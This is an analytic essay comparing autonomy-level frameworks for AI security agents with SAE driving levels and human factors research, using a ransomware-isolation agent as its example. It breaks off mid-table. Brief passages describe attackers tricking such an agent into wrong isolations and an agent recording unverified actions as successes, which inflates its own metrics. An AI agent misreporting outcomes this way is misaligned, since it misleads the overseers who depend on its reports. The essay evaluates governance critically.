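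SAE excludes the choice of destination from the driving task, so its levels describe driving toward a goal that a person has already set. An agent that finds ransomware on a domain controller has to weigh keeping the organization's logins working against protecting its files. That decision is closer to choosing a destination than to changing lanes, and Nelson and colleagues expect senior leaders to reserve such decisions for themselves. A SOC level that covers it would therefore give the agent a kind of authority that SAE's levels were never meant to describe.

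**The design domain** carries over better. For our agent, it might be limited to company workstations that have a current inventory record and a working connection to the EDR software, a type of detection with a known error rate, and at most five isolations per incident. SAE International allows a design domain to reflect business considerations, such as risk management, as well as technical limits. The domain controller can therefore be outside the agent's design domain even though the agent is able to isolate it.

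Level 3 and 4 cars have to enforce their own operating limits. Our agent can do this only if it correctly identifies the type of machine it is working on. If it is limited to workstations and mistakes a server for one, it will operate outside its limits without detecting the error.

A car can also misread its surroundings, but a security agent faces attackers who deliberately try to get past its checks. An attacker who learns that the agent never isolates servers can work from a server, or rename a compromised laptop to look like one. An attacker who wants an outage could imitate ransomware on the domain controller so that the agent disconnects it. The agent's operational design domain therefore has to include assumptions about what attackers know and what they can tamper with. Those assumptions can fail a week after testing, even if nobody in the organization has changed anything.

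The fallback-ready user would be the analyst on call. A phone by the bed may be enough to make the analyst receptive, but SAE also requires the person to be able to take over. If the agent has isolated the only domain controller, the analyst may be unable to log in to release it. The analyst would still be listed as on call, just as J3016 still counts a sleeping user as fallback-ready.

The larger difficulty is reaction time. Wendling told Brooke and Visnic that it makes no sense to hand over driving when safety depends on a fast reaction, and that German law already reflects this. A Level 3 car must get through every such situation itself and only then ask the person to drive. SOC frameworks, by contrast, often let the software act alone when little is at stake and have people decide on high-impact actions, which may be the most urgent ones. This is a reasonable way to keep the software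 from wrongly isolating the domain controller, but it brings in the human fallback at the point where a car designer would consider a human too slow.

The survey cited by Shuja gives an average delay of 56 minutes. In that time, ransomware that encrypts 200 documents a minute would encrypt about 11,000. An organization could shorten the delay by keeping an analyst on duty all night, but paying for continuous readiness is part of what people hope to avoid through automation.

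A car also has one driver on one road, and from the user's standpoint its automated features engage one after another, so it operates at one level at any moment. In a SOC, a playbook may isolate one laptop while an agent investigates forty others and an analyst works on the domain controller by hand, so no single level describes the whole operation. The same analyst may also be the fallback for dozens of requests at once when a faulty update produces false alarms for two hours, as one from Microsoft did.

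The remote staff of a driverless fleet are probably a better model for analysts than the person in the driver's seat. SAE International introduced definitions for these remote roles in 2021. In Wendling's example, a driverless car is stuck behind a double-parked vehicle. If a person in the operations center sends instructions and the car passes the obstacle itself, that is remote assistance, and the car can be at Level 4. If the person has to steer it with a joystick, that is remote driving, and the car is at Level 3. An analyst who tells our agent that a machine is only a test server, and then lets it carry on, is doing something like remote assistance, while an analyst who has to isolate the machine by hand in the EDR console is doing something like remote driving.

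The analogy with driving is weakest for the safe stop. A car that has lost a sensor can often reduce the danger by stopping, because much of the danger comes from its own movement. Stopping isn't always safe, and SAE International accepts that a system may have to compare the risks of continuing, pulling over and stopping in its lane. But when our agent stops, the attack continues.

For the laptop, isolation is a fairly good minimal risk condition. It stops the ransomware from spreading and causes little disruption, although it may not stop the ransomware from encrypting files on the laptop. The domain controller has no equally safe state. The closest is Microsoft's partial containment, which keeps logins running. It resembles the "limp-home mode" that SAE describes, in which a damaged car keeps moving with reduced speed or range.

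If a Level 3 user ignores the request to take over, the car may stop in its lane and switch on its hazard lights. SAE calls this a failure mitigation strategy and keeps it separate from fallback. An approval gate needs a similar default for requests that expire unanswered, because otherwise the ransomware keeps running while the software waits. On the laptop, the default could reasonably be isolation. On the domain controller, it could be partial containment and a call to a second person.

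### Which frameworks kept more than the numbers

Zeltser's *Security Autonomy Matrix* keeps more of what makes the driving levels informative than the other frameworks do. Its sample entry for isolation specifies a domain (limits on machines and detections) and a fallback (a named approver and an after-hours contact). SAE calls the combination of a level and a domain a usage specification, and requires both to describe a feature accurately at any level from 1 to 4, so "Level 3" alone is an incomplete description of a car, and likewise of a security agent.

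Reavis, Shuja, and Mohsin and colleagues outline both elements at Level 3, where the software works within limits and people handle the exceptions. Reavis's option to roll a plan back to a checkpoint is the closest that any of the main frameworks comes to a safe stop, although a rollback restores only what the agent changed, not what the attacker encrypted in the meantime. Gartner's Level 4 has guardrails, but its human review comes after the event, so it is not a fallback.

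Arista keeps the distinction in SAE J3016 between a limited and an unlimited domain, and SentinelOne's scale from 0 to 5 keeps the handover to a person at Level 3. SentinelOne's maturity model and Darktrace's model share much less with J3016 than their numbering suggests, because their levels don't differ by domain or fallback.

None of these level definitions appears to require the software to reach a safe state when nobody responds to its request for help. In a car, that requirement is the main difference between Levels 3 and 4. A SOC can therefore move to "high autonomy" by having the agent ask people less often, without deciding what the agent should do when it can't handle a situation and no analyst is available.

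### Objections from driving research

Stayton and Stilgoe (2020), in *It's Time to Rethink Levels of Automation for Self-Driving Vehicles*, argue that the SAE levels began as a way to give engineers clarity and now serve technology developers far more than the public. They would rather discuss the conditions under which a vehicle works. Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomic Odyssey*, summarize the complaint that the scale implies that automation rises in a straight line, that it replaces human tasks one for one, and that higher levels are better.

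SAE answers in J3016 that the levels are nominal, meaning that the numbers are only names and Level 4 is not better than Level 2. Kim and colleagues reply that people still read them as a ranking, and suggest that a future scheme might avoid numbers. The objection is stronger for SOC scales, because several of their authors intend a ranking and so can't use SAE's defense. SentinelOne calls its scale a maturity model, and Shuja sets Level 4 as the goal. A SOC that requires approval for actions on the domain controller may have made the right decision, but on such a scale it looks immature.

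The more practical complaint is that people confuse Levels 2 and 3. Kim and colleagues cite a survey in which 92% of European consumers believed they could already buy a self-driving car, before the first Level 3 car had reached the European market. Some Level 2 systems now let drivers take their hands off the wheel, which makes them harder to distinguish from Level 3, and suppliers including ZF and Mobileye have promoted systems as "L2+". Wendling told Brooke and Visnic that there is "no such thing as Level 2-Plus". Either the person has to pay attention or the system does the whole driving task, and a system that does the whole task except when it makes mistakes is not at Level 3. She also pointed out that J3016 is an engineering standard, written for people who will take the time to read it.

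That defense is weaker in a SOC because the people who buy and run the software are specialists, and papers and product pages written for them still use "human-on-the-loop" and "autonomous" loosely. SAE can rule that its driving scale has no half-levels, but at least eleven SOC scales are in circulation with no common standard behind them, so nobody has the authority to reject a vendor's claim to Level 3.5.

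Kim and colleagues also object that a single number combines what a system can do, where it can do it, and what the person must do. SAE International concedes that the level and the domain are independent and that it combined them for simplicity. Its remedy is the usage specification, which helps only if people quote the domain along with the number. SOC scales have the same problem, and Shuja's scale makes it worse by adding the share of incidents that software resolves. However, the evidence from Kim and colleagues is thin, coming mainly from a three-hour workshop with seven experts in Europe, and they acknowledge that a clearly better taxonomy is hard to propose.

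Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute reduces the six SAE levels to three modes: assisted, automated and autonomous driving. As Kim and colleagues describe it, the driver keeps full responsibility in the assisted mode, while in the automated mode the vehicle has full responsibility until it asks the driver to resume. Three modes are easier to remember than six levels, but neither a vehicle nor a security agent can be held accountable for its failures. Wendling defends J3016 as a convention that could have been different but is comprehensive and coherent, and without which people couldn't have these arguments.

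Koopman (2021), in *We're Using the Wrong Tools to Educate Drivers About Vehicle Automation*, proposes modes based on who is responsible for driving, for driving safety and for other safety matters. These modes describe the isolation of a domain controller better than a single level number does, because the responsibilities can belong to different parties. An agent might carry out the isolation while the incident response lead is responsible for deciding whether it was justified and someone else is responsible for keeping logins available.

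## What the frameworks take from human factors research

Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, had a numbered scale of automation 36 years before SAE published one for cars. At one of its ten levels, software announces what it is about to do and proceeds unless somebody objects in time. None of the six main SOC frameworks has such a level, although a SOC could easily set up an isolation agent to work that way. Researchers have since split the scale into several, and some now want to drop levels, but the SOC frameworks reflect little of this work.

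### The ten levels and the timed veto

Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied how people control undersea vehicles from a distance, particularly the vehicles' mechanical arms and sensors. They set out ten ways of dividing a decision between a person and a computer. In the version that later researchers usually quote, the levels are roughly these:

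1. The person decides and does everything.
2. The computer offers a full set of options.
3. The computer narrows the options to a few.
4. The computer recommends one option.
5. The computer carries out its recommendation if the person approves.
6. The computer gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. The computer acts, then always informs the person.
8. The computer acts and informs the person only if asked.
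9. The computer acts and itself determines whether to inform the person.
10. The computer decides and acts without regard to the person.

At Level 5, our laptop stays on the network until an analyst approves the isolation. At Level 6, the system warns the analyst that it will isolate the laptop in, say, two minutes, and does so unless the analyst stops it. At Level 7, the system isolates the laptop and then tells the analyst.

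Levels 5 and 6 could look almost the same on a screen, with one message to one analyst and a button that prevents the isolation. If the analyst on call doesn't respond, perhaps because they are asleep, the Level 5 agent treats the silence as a refusal and leaves the domain controller connected, while the Level 6 agent treats it as approval and takes the controller offline.

An analyst who sleeps through the countdown hasn't consented to anything. Whoever chose the default and the length of the countdown made the real decision, possibly months earlier and with only laptops in mind. But the log may show only that the analyst didn't object, which could make the analyst look responsible if something goes wrong overnight.

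The length of the countdown matters too. In the original 1978 wording, the computer informs the person in plenty of time to stop it, whereas the later version allows only a restricted time. A SOC can't easily offer plenty of time, because ransomware that encrypts 200 documents a minute would encrypt 400 during a two-minute countdown. With a ten-second countdown, the analyst would have time to read little more than the machine's name, so the agent would in effect be at Level 7.

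A timed veto suits the laptop better than the domain controller, because the agent isolates the machine if nobody answers. A SOC may also have a timed veto without realizing it. If the agent isolates the laptop when a message labeled "approval request" expires, it is working at Level 6.

The SOC frameworks skip the level at which software announces an action and waits before taking it. Zeltser, Gartner and SRA each go directly from software that needs approval for every action to software that acts alone within limits. Reavis lets people pause or cancel a plan while it runs, but they must approve it first. Mohsin and colleagues come close at their Level 3, where analysts can watch response actions in real time and override them, but the software doesn't announce each action and wait before taking it.

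An agent with a timed veto has no obvious autonomy level in a SOC. A vendor could truthfully say either that a person can stop every isolation or that none needs a person's approval. Zeltser's definitions would probably put the agent at Level 3 because it doesn't need approval, but that level would also cover an agent that gives no warning.

### One scale for each of four functions

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens revised the earlier ten-level scale in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000). The ten levels mostly concern choosing an action and carrying it out, and cover little of how anyone learns what is going on. The 2000 model has four functions: acquiring information, analyzing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Designers can automate each one to a different degree, from fully manual to fully automatic, so a system gets a profile instead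 of a single level. Under the model, designers judge a profile first by its effect on human performance, then by factors such as the automation's reliability and the consequences of a wrong action.

The isolation agent that needs approval for each machine has this profile:

| Function | What the agent does | What the analyst does | Degree of automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Acquiring information** | Reads the alert and chooses its own searches of the logs | Nothing required | High |
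| **Analyzing it** | Connects the evidence, concludes that it is ransomware and works out what kind of machine it is | Reads the agent's summary | High |
| **Choosing an action** | Recommends isolation | Approves or refuses | Middle |
| **Carrying it out** | Sends the isolation command | Nothing required | High |

The approval gate affects only one of the four functions. Another agent might do much less than ours. An analyst searches the logs, looks up the machine and concludes that it has ransomware. The agent then consults the SOC's written procedures, recommends isolation and sends the command once the analyst approves. This agent has a low degree of automation for the first two functions and the same degree as ours for the other two. Both agents are at Level 1 in Reavis's framework, Level 2 in Zeltser's and Level 3 in Gartner's, because those levels depend on who approves the action.

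If the domain controller had a misleading name, our agent might mistake it for a workstation and describe it as one in the approval request. An analyst who trusted the description would then approve taking the domain controller offline. With the other agent, the analyst would already have looked up the machine and would probably notice that it was a domain controller.

The analyst has the same authority in both cases, but our agent has already determined the facts the decision depends on. The autonomy level shows who may refuse, but not whether that person has any independent reason to refuse. The analyst could check the inventory before approving, but that would use up some of the time the agent was supposed to save.

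Shuja's scale covers similar functions but adds automation to them in a fixed order, so no level fits an old playbook that isolates a machine automatically after almost no analysis. SRA is closer to the 2000 model because it separates trust in a verdict from trust in an action, though it still places both on a single scale.

The framework by Mohsin and colleagues goes furthest in the other direction. They define autonomy, *A*, as a number from 0 to 1, and human involvement, *H*, as whatever is left:

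*H* = 1 − *A*

Blocking a known malicious address is assigned an autonomy of 0.8 to 1.0, which leaves 0 to 0.2 for people. Investigating an attack on a previously unknown software flaw is assigned an autonomy of only 0.1 to 0.3.

The formula assumes that human involvement falls whenever autonomy rises. That is plausible for a single narrow task, but it doesn't fit our agent, which does nearly all of the investigation while an analyst approves or rejects every isolation. A value of 0.7 might be a fair average of the agent's four functions, but it wouldn't show that a person fully controls one of them.

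Mohsin and colleagues' own case study shows the difficulty. They tested CyberAlly, an assistant built on a language model, in a simulated SOC for a port. They rate it Level 2 overall, with analysts keeping control over key actions. But they also describe it isolating an automated train's industrial controllers before suggesting a wider inspection, and analysts reversing its unintended blocks. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, an action that people can only reverse afterward is at Level 7 or higher. They also report changing CyberAlly's autonomy by task, which is sensible but makes the single Level 2 rating less informative.

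### The case against levels

Military advisers in the United States rejected levels of autonomy well before most of the SOC frameworks appeared. *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) presents the findings of a task force of the Defense Science Board, a committee that gives the Secretary of Defense independent advice. The task force reviewed many studies of "levels of autonomy" that the Department of Defense had funded, and found them unhelpful for design and even counterproductive. It objected mainly that they draw attention to the computer and away from how the computer and its operator work together. It also objected that they imply a system can stay at one level for an entire mission. A briefing by the board recommends that the department abandon efforts to define levels.

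The task force thought the military was using too little automation. It proposed that designers explicitly assign each cognitive function, and responsibility for it, to a person or a computer, and accept that the assignment may change with the phase of a mission and the rank of the people involved.

This carries over easily to a SOC. Overnight, an agent might be free to isolate laptops as soon as it detects ransomware. Once the incident response lead has taken charge and wants to watch the attacker for another hour, the agent would need permission to isolate anything. In both cases, someone more senior would make decisions about the domain controller. Recording all of this would take a table rather than a single number.

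*The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (Bradshaw et al., 2013) makes a related argument. Two of the myths it rejects are that autonomy has only one dimension and that levels of autonomy are a useful scientific basis for planning. It distinguishes self-sufficiency, which is how well a system can manage without help, from self-directedness, which is how free it is from outside control. An agent can have much more of one than the other. Ours can investigate and isolate a machine without help, but it needs permission to isolate one. This is close to the distinction between capability and authority. SentinelOne's maturity model, whose levels rise with the technology, mostly tracks capability.

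Some industries have tried levels of automation and abandoned them. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, cite a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration on how airlines use cockpit automation. Several airlines at first had policies that ranked the automation in a strict hierarchy. With experience, they found that no such hierarchy existed, because pilots can combine the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features in many ways. The airlines then rewrote their policies to let pilots choose the combination that suited the situation.

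Jamieson and Skraaning also describe a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling. A technical group had spent five or six meetings reviewing levels of automation, including Sheridan and Verplank's. When the speaker asked whether anyone in the room found the idea useful, nobody said yes. This is only one anecdote, but the scales were meant to help engineers like these.

The dispute peaked in a 2018 special issue of the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making*. David Kaber, who has worked on levels of automation since the 1990s, wrote the lead article, and other specialists replied. Kaber defended levels but listed the criticisms of them. EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* quotes one that matters a great deal for a SOC, which is that levels "do not identify responsibility for system outcomes."

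Jamieson and Skraaning's reply to Kaber focuses on evidence. Researchers had hoped that levels would let designers predict people's performance, workload and understanding of the situation. A 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments by Onnasch and colleagues seemed to support this. Jamieson and Skraaning point out that only four of the 18 used anyone other than students. Across those four and their own study of licensed nuclear plant operators in a full-scale simulator, 12 of the 15 correlations with the degree of automation were zero.

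That result is weaker than it looks because the method ranks outcomes by statistical significance, so a real effect that a small study fails to detect can count as zero. Jamieson and Skraaning also have doubts about the method. Still, the burden of proof is on anyone who claims that a level predicts how experts will behave, and five studies with mostly null results don't meet it.

Performance at a middle level of automation may not even fall between performance at the levels above and below it. In an earlier experiment, Endsley and Kaber found that people and a computer generating options together did worse than either did alone (*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, 1999).

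### What the defenders reply

According to Jamieson and Skraaning, Kaber wanted to keep levels mainly because they are useful and designers have nothing better. He wanted more detailed levels that describe how people are likely to respond when the automation works and when it fails. Jamieson and Skraaning answer that a model that predicts badly isn't useful in a safety-critical system, and that the lack of a replacement is no reason to keep it. They note that researchers have been refining the idea for 65 years.

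Other defenders conceded more. *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* (Wickens, 2017) argues that simplifying the model in some places and elaborating it in others can meet some of Kaber's concerns. Endsley's reply, as summarized in *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods* (Kaber, 2019), accepts that levels are useful but that designers need a broader model in which the level is one of several variables. In *Situation awareness and the future of automation*, Endsley sets the level separately for each function and lets it change over time as needed. This approach is closer to what the Defense Science Board wanted than to giving a whole product one number.

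Sheridan was less optimistic than most of the defenders. In a reply quoted by EE World, he doubts that dividing work between people and machines can be made a science, and expects design to remain mostly a matter of experience, art, and trial and error.

Much of this debate is about whether levels help designers predict human performance, but SOC frameworks often use levels for something else. Gartner's rule that a Level 3 agent needs approval for each action is clear even if nobody can predict how carefully analysts will review those actions. The experimental evidence is therefore a weak objection to a scale that only records permission, and a stronger one to a framework such as the one by Mohsin and colleagues, which ties its levels to trust, workload and analysts' situational awareness.

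The objection about responsibility applies to both kinds. Requiring an analyst to approve each isolation doesn't settle who is responsible if the analyst approves isolating a domain controller because the agent gave them false information. More detailed levels of the sort Kaber proposed wouldn't settle it either, because they describe how people respond to automation, not their responsibility for the result.

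Naikar, another contributor, objected that levels describe who does what at a given moment and leave out who *can* do what. As Kaber summarizes it, Naikar wanted designers to map where the abilities of people and machines overlap, so that work can move between them. In our example, that map would show whether anyone can still release the domain controller if the agent's isolation of it has locked out the analysts. The SOC levels don't include this information, which is probably more urgent during an outage than the level itself.

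Jamieson and Skraaning also raise questions from their work on nuclear plants that they found research on levels did not help them answer. They ask whether operators should deal with many separate automated agents or with one that coordinates the rest, and whether one member of the crew or everyone should talk to the agents. A SOC with several agents faces the same choices. If one agent investigates and another isolates, each could have a clear autonomy level even if nobody has decided which analyst is responsible for the handover between them.

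### What the SOC frameworks actually cite

Of the six main SOC frameworks, Zeltser's has the clearest link to human factors research, because it cites the 2000 paper as a precedent for setting levels by function. *Humans and Automation*, Tilbury and Flowerday's 2024 review, also draws on levels of automation from human factors and uses them in a matrix of four relationships between people and automation in a SOC.

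Mohsin and colleagues cite that review, so some of the older research reaches them indirectly. They do not cite Sheridan and Verplank or the 2000 paper. They cite Endsley for a model of situation awareness, not for work on levels. They say that SAE's standard inspired their scale, and when they describe its range from Level 0 to Level 5, they cite Stayton and Stilgoe, who argue for rethinking those levels.

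Another SOC project, by Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, is closer to the direction human factors research has taken. In its three modes, software handles routine alerts, offers suggestions, or explores a complex threat together with an analyst. A SOC can switch between modes as the situation changes. The modes are not steps toward full autonomy, so using the third one often doesn't mean a SOC is less advanced.

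Among the remaining frameworks, Reavis's started from SAE's levels, as did Arista's and probably Shuja's. Gartner's levels and SentinelOne's maturity model don't clearly draw on either SAE or human factors research. Similar wording can't prove where an author got an idea, but none of these scales has that research's timed veto or its separate setting for each of the four functions.

The SAE driving levels may be part of the reason the veto is missing. A car can't announce every turn of the wheel and wait for objections, so those levels have no equivalent, and anyone who started from them would have had no reason to think of a veto. This explanation fits Zeltser less well, because the 2000 paper reprints the ten levels, including the one with the veto.

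## How a system is assigned a level

Most of the SOC frameworks describe their levels but not how to assign a system to one. Two of the six main ones also give a method. Shuja scores a system on four dimensions and takes the lowest score, while Mohsin and colleagues calculate autonomy with a formula. Neither method works well on the isolation agent. Taking the lowest score can give a low level to an agent with a great deal of power, and the formula can give a level just short of the top for a domain controller at maximum risk.

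### The lowest of four scores

One of Shuja's dimensions is decision scope, the kinds of decisions the AI makes without a person starting the process. Another is the autonomous action rate, the percentage of all incidents that the AI handles from detection through documentation without a person approving or changing anything. The remaining two are the role left to people and governance, which ranges from basic model tuning at Level 1 to a comprehensive set of policies at Level 4.

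Only the action rate has a number for every level. Shuja proposes 0% at Levels 0 and 1, 0–10% at Level 2, 20–50% at Level 3, 70–90% at Level 4 and 99–100% at Level 5. A SOC whose software resolves 15%, 60% or 95% of incidents falls between levels. The Level 4 targets are also hard to reconcile. Software at that level should escalate fewer than 10% of incidents, but at an action rate of 70% it doesn't resolve 30% alone, so people would have to step into at least 20% without an escalation. Shuja offers the figures as starting points, based on personal experience and industry data, and wants others to test them.

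Suppose an agent closes 800 routine phishing cases out of a SOC's 1,000 incidents in a month, while an analyst approves every isolation. The action rate is 80%, in the middle of the Level 4 range. If the company then buys a better email filter that blocks 700 of the phishing emails before they become incidents, the agent closes 100 incidents out of 300. Its rate drops to 33%, which is in the Level 3 range, even though the agent and its permissions haven't changed.

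Taking the lowest score prevents the SOC from claiming Level 4 here, because the agent's decision scope is below Level 4. But the same rule can make a powerful agent look harmless. In Shuja's example, a system with Level 3 decision scope and Level 1 governance counts as Level 1, because governance limits what the system can safely do. At Level 1, AI ranks alerts and people make every decision about them. An agent that isolates laptops by itself, with no defined boundaries or audit trail, would therefore get the same label as a tool that only ranks alerts. An organization could even lower its agent from Level 3 to Level 1 by removing the controls on it, without reducing what the agent can do.

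A low action rate has the same effect under this rule. An agent that may isolate any machine without asking, but acts in only 5 of the 1,000 incidents, has a rate of 0.5% and can't be above Level 2.

The rule makes sense if a level is a grade that vendors have to earn, because it stops them from claiming Level 3 for an unsafe product. But the resulting level is a poor warning to people affected by the agent, who would learn more from the highest score or from all four scores reported separately.

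OmniSense, a platform sold by Shuja's company, SIRP Labs, doesn't fit neatly on the scale either. Shuja describes it as aimed at Level 3, where people approve high-impact actions. But its "confidence gate" lets it take a high-impact action without approval when its confidence is high, provided it keeps an audit trail and notifies someone. After a high-confidence detection on the domain controller, OmniSense would take the controller offline and a person would find out afterward. That is closer to Level 4, which SIRP hopes to reach eventually.

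### Autonomy from a formula

Mohsin and colleagues calculate autonomy, *A*, from a task's complexity (*C*), its risk (*R*) and analysts' trust in the AI (*T*), each on a scale from 0 to 1:

*A* = 1 − (λ₁*C* + λ₂*R*)(1 − *T*)

The formula weights complexity by λ₁ and risk by λ₂, adds them, multiplies the sum by the lack of trust, and subtracts the result from 1. Trust is a weighted average of how well the AI explains itself, how well it has performed and how certain it is.

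A value of about 0 is Level 0, 0.2–0.4 is Level 1, 0.4–0.6 is Level 2, 0.7–0.8 is Level 3, and 0.9–1.0 is Level 4. The table below applies the formula to our two machines, using illustrative inputs and setting both weights to 0.5.

| | Laptop | Domain controller |
|---|---|---|
| **Complexity (*C*)** | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| **Risk (*R*)** | 0.4 | 1 |
| **Trust (*T*)** | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| **Autonomy (*A*)** | 1 − (0.15 + 0.20) × 0.2 = 0.93 | 1 − (0.15 + 0.50) × 0.2 = 0.87 |
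| **Human involvement (*H* = 1 − *A*)** | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| **Level** | 4 | None |

The domain controller has the highest possible risk, but its score is only 0.06 below the laptop's. It falls in the gap between Levels 3 and 4, so the framework doesn't specify what the agent may do. If trust rises from 0.8 to 0.85, its score reaches 0.90 and it enters Level 4, where AI contains ransomware by itself and analysts periodically audit its decisions.

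Risk matters so little here because the formula multiplies it by the lack of trust. At *T* = 1 the lack of trust is zero, so autonomy is 1 for every task, however dangerous. Perfect trust would normally require perfect explanations, a perfect record and no uncertainty, so a SOC may never reach it. Even so, the formula lets trust offset risk, although trust is about how likely the agent is to be wrong and risk is about how much damage a mistake would do. A thousand correct laptop isolations would improve the agent's record and so raise its autonomy on the domain controller, unless someone scored trust separately for each kind of machine.

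A smaller problem is that the weights, each of which can be anything from 0 to 1, don't have to add up to 1, unlike the weights for trust. If both weights are 1, complexity and risk are at their maximum, and trust is 0, then *A* = 1 − 2 = −1, and human involvement is 2 on a scale that ends at 1. Requiring the weights to add up to 1 would fix this.

Whatever weights are chosen, *H* = 1 − *A* rules out our agent's combination of high automation and high human control. The right to refuse an action isn't a share of the work. The laptop's 0.07 might mean that an analyst approves 7% of isolations or does 7% of the work on each, but it can't mean that an analyst must approve all of them, which is what a SOC would most want to record.

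Mohsin and colleagues' case study of CyberAlly, the assistant in the simulated port, does not test the formula. The attackers targeted depth sensors, a conveyor belt and an autonomous train. Mohsin and colleagues report that the share of false positives fell from 70% to 35%, investigation time from three hours to one, and average response time from eight hours to 90 minutes, while the share of tickets created automatically rose from 10% to 75%.

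The CyberAlly study did not calculate *A*, *C*, *R* or *T* for any task or compare the same assistant at different levels. It calls the assistant's misclassifications rare but doesn't count them or report how many healthy machines the assistant isolated. The results suggest that CyberAlly was useful in a simulation, but they can't show that Level 2 was the right level for it.

### Who assigns the level

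SAE leaves a driving feature's level to its manufacturer, whereas Shuja also rates competitors' products. In April 2026, Shuja placed OmniSense at Level 3, noting that SIRP designed it toward that level, and described a Prophet Security product as showing some aspects of Level 3. Dropzone AI, Intezer and D3 Morpheus are at Level 2, and the assistants from CrowdStrike, Microsoft, SentinelOne and Google are at Level 1, so no competitor ranks above SIRP. Shuja acknowledges that the placements rest on public descriptions and that a verified Level 3 would need independent measurement, which OmniSense doesn't have. No placement comes with an action rate or a score for each dimension, so readers can't check any of them against the rule.

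The *AI SOC Technoscope Series* (2026), a comparison of 18 products by the analyst firm SACR, gives a different impression of some of the same companies. SACR used vendor briefings, live demonstrations, documents and interviews with practitioners, and states that no vendor relationship influenced the rankings. For heavily regulated organizations, it places CrowdStrike among the products that combine strong powers to act with strong controls. The ratings differ partly because Shuja rated CrowdStrike's assistant, while SACR looked at the company's wider response tools. A buyer who sees CrowdStrike at Level 1 could easily miss that difference. OmniSense isn't among the 18, but SACR cautions that leaving a product out isn't a judgment against it.

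SACR considers which response actions a buyer could safely delegate to each product, and in what kind of environment, rather than giving products an autonomy level. It found that the clearest difference between vendors is whether they verify outcomes. Many can show that another system accepted a request to act, but far fewer check that the action worked. If our agent sends the EDR software a request to isolate a laptop that someone has just closed, the software may accept the request hours before it can isolate the laptop. An agent that counted this as a success would record the incident as contained and raise its own action rate.

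Outsiders can also rate products from documents, without testing them. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) lists autonomy levels and other details for 30 widely used agents, compiled this way. Public information was missing for 135 of the 240 safety-related entries, and only four of the 30 developers sent substantive comments on the draft. The index excludes products built for a single field, so it is little help to a SOC.

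Raters have no standard method to follow, a point *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) makes about AI agents in general. The survey *Defining AI Agents* (2026) lists several bases for measuring autonomy, including the agent's performance on tasks, the agent's role and the user's role. Reavis asks how to verify that a system operates at its claimed level and what evidence an audit would need, but leaves both questions open. Reavis also estimates that most organizations that use AI agents have no formal classification and decide on autonomy ad hoc.

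### Autonomy certificates

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) proposes that an outside body certify an agent's level. It defines five levels by the user's role: operator at Level 1, then collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. It treats the level as a design decision, separate from capability. Our agent investigates alone but needs a person to approve each isolation, which probably puts it at the paper's Level 4.

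A certificate would state the highest level at which an agent may operate with a particular model, prompts and tools, in a particular environment. To get one, a developer would submit a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", which is an argument, backed by evidence, that the agent behaves at a given level and no higher. An outside body, which could be a government agency, a nonprofit or a company, would run its own private tests before issuing the certificate. If the agent's tools or environment changed, the developer would have to renew the certificate, although minor updates might get a faster review.

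This would remove the conflict of interest in a vendor's rating of its own product. It also makes the level a limit on the agent, which is more useful for safety than a grade to aim for. In a SOC, however, the developer holds the certificate while the customer decides what the agent can reach. If an engineer adds the domain controller to a group of machines that the agent can isolate, the environment has changed and the certificate should lapse, but the developer may never hear about it.

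A certificate might not show that a person is in charge, because Feng and colleagues count another AI agent as a possible user. If one agent requested approval to isolate the domain controller and a second agent gave it, the arrangement would still fit Level 4.

Feng and colleagues sketch an "assisted evaluation" for finding an agent's level. Testers choose a pass mark and first run the agent without help on a set of tasks. If it passes, it is at Level 5. If it fails, they run it again with a user who can approve or reject its actions, then with one who also gives advice, and so on until it passes. The least user involvement the agent needs to pass determines its level.

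That procedure measures how much help an agent needs, which can differ from how much permission it waits for. Suppose an agent isolates machines without asking. In the unassisted round, it takes a healthy domain controller offline and fails. In the next round, a tester rejects that isolation, so the agent passes and is assigned Level 4. A more accurate agent with the same permissions would be assigned Level 5, so the more dangerous agent can get the lower level, as with Shuja's rule.

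### What independent tests measure

Shuja wants a vendor-neutral benchmark that covers an incident from beginning to end, and found none in April 2026. Tests from 2025 and 2026 cover parts of an incident.

The closest model for outside testing may be the ATT&CK Evaluations, in which MITRE, a US nonprofit, tests commercial security products by imitating real attackers. One scenario in the 2025 round drew on Scattered Spider, a group known for tricking employees and getting around multi-factor authentication. Forrester's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return* notes that MITRE doesn't judge which outcomes are better, and that many practitioners struggle to interpret the data. The results can help a buyer compare how well products detect and prevent attacks, but they don't indicate a product's autonomy level.

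The Cloud Security Alliance's *Beyond the Hype* (2025) compared analysts who investigated simulated alerts with and without Dropzone AI. Those who had the tool finished 45–61% faster and were 22–29% more accurate. This supports using AI to assist analysts, but it isn't evidence of how the tool would perform without them.

In *SIR-Bench* (Begimher, Leo and colleagues, 2026), Amazon Web Services tested its own response agent on 794 cases based on 129 incident patterns. The agent recognized 97.1% of the real attacks but rejected only 73.4% of the false alarms. If our agent had the same error rates and isolated a laptop whenever it classified an alert as a real attack, about 27 of every 100 false alarms would take a working laptop offline.

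Some benchmarks don't have models carry out a response. *Cyber Defense Benchmark* (Chona, Kozlov and Kumar, 2026) has models hunt for threats in Windows logs. *SecRespond* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave 23 models the alerts and a read-only disk copy from each of ten compromised machines. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, scored 72.4%, and no model found every problem on any one machine and planned a fix for each. All the models were better at finding problems than at planning repairs. Because the models only wrote plans, the scores can't show whether a model would act without permission.

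*OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) is closer to our example. In this simulation, models can isolate machines, block domains and reset users' accounts while an attack continues. Barnes scores what the models do, regardless of what they write in their reports, and ran each of four models through 40 episodes of up to 15 steps.

| Model | Episodes with any containment | Episodes with a wrong containment | Average step of first containment | Overall score |
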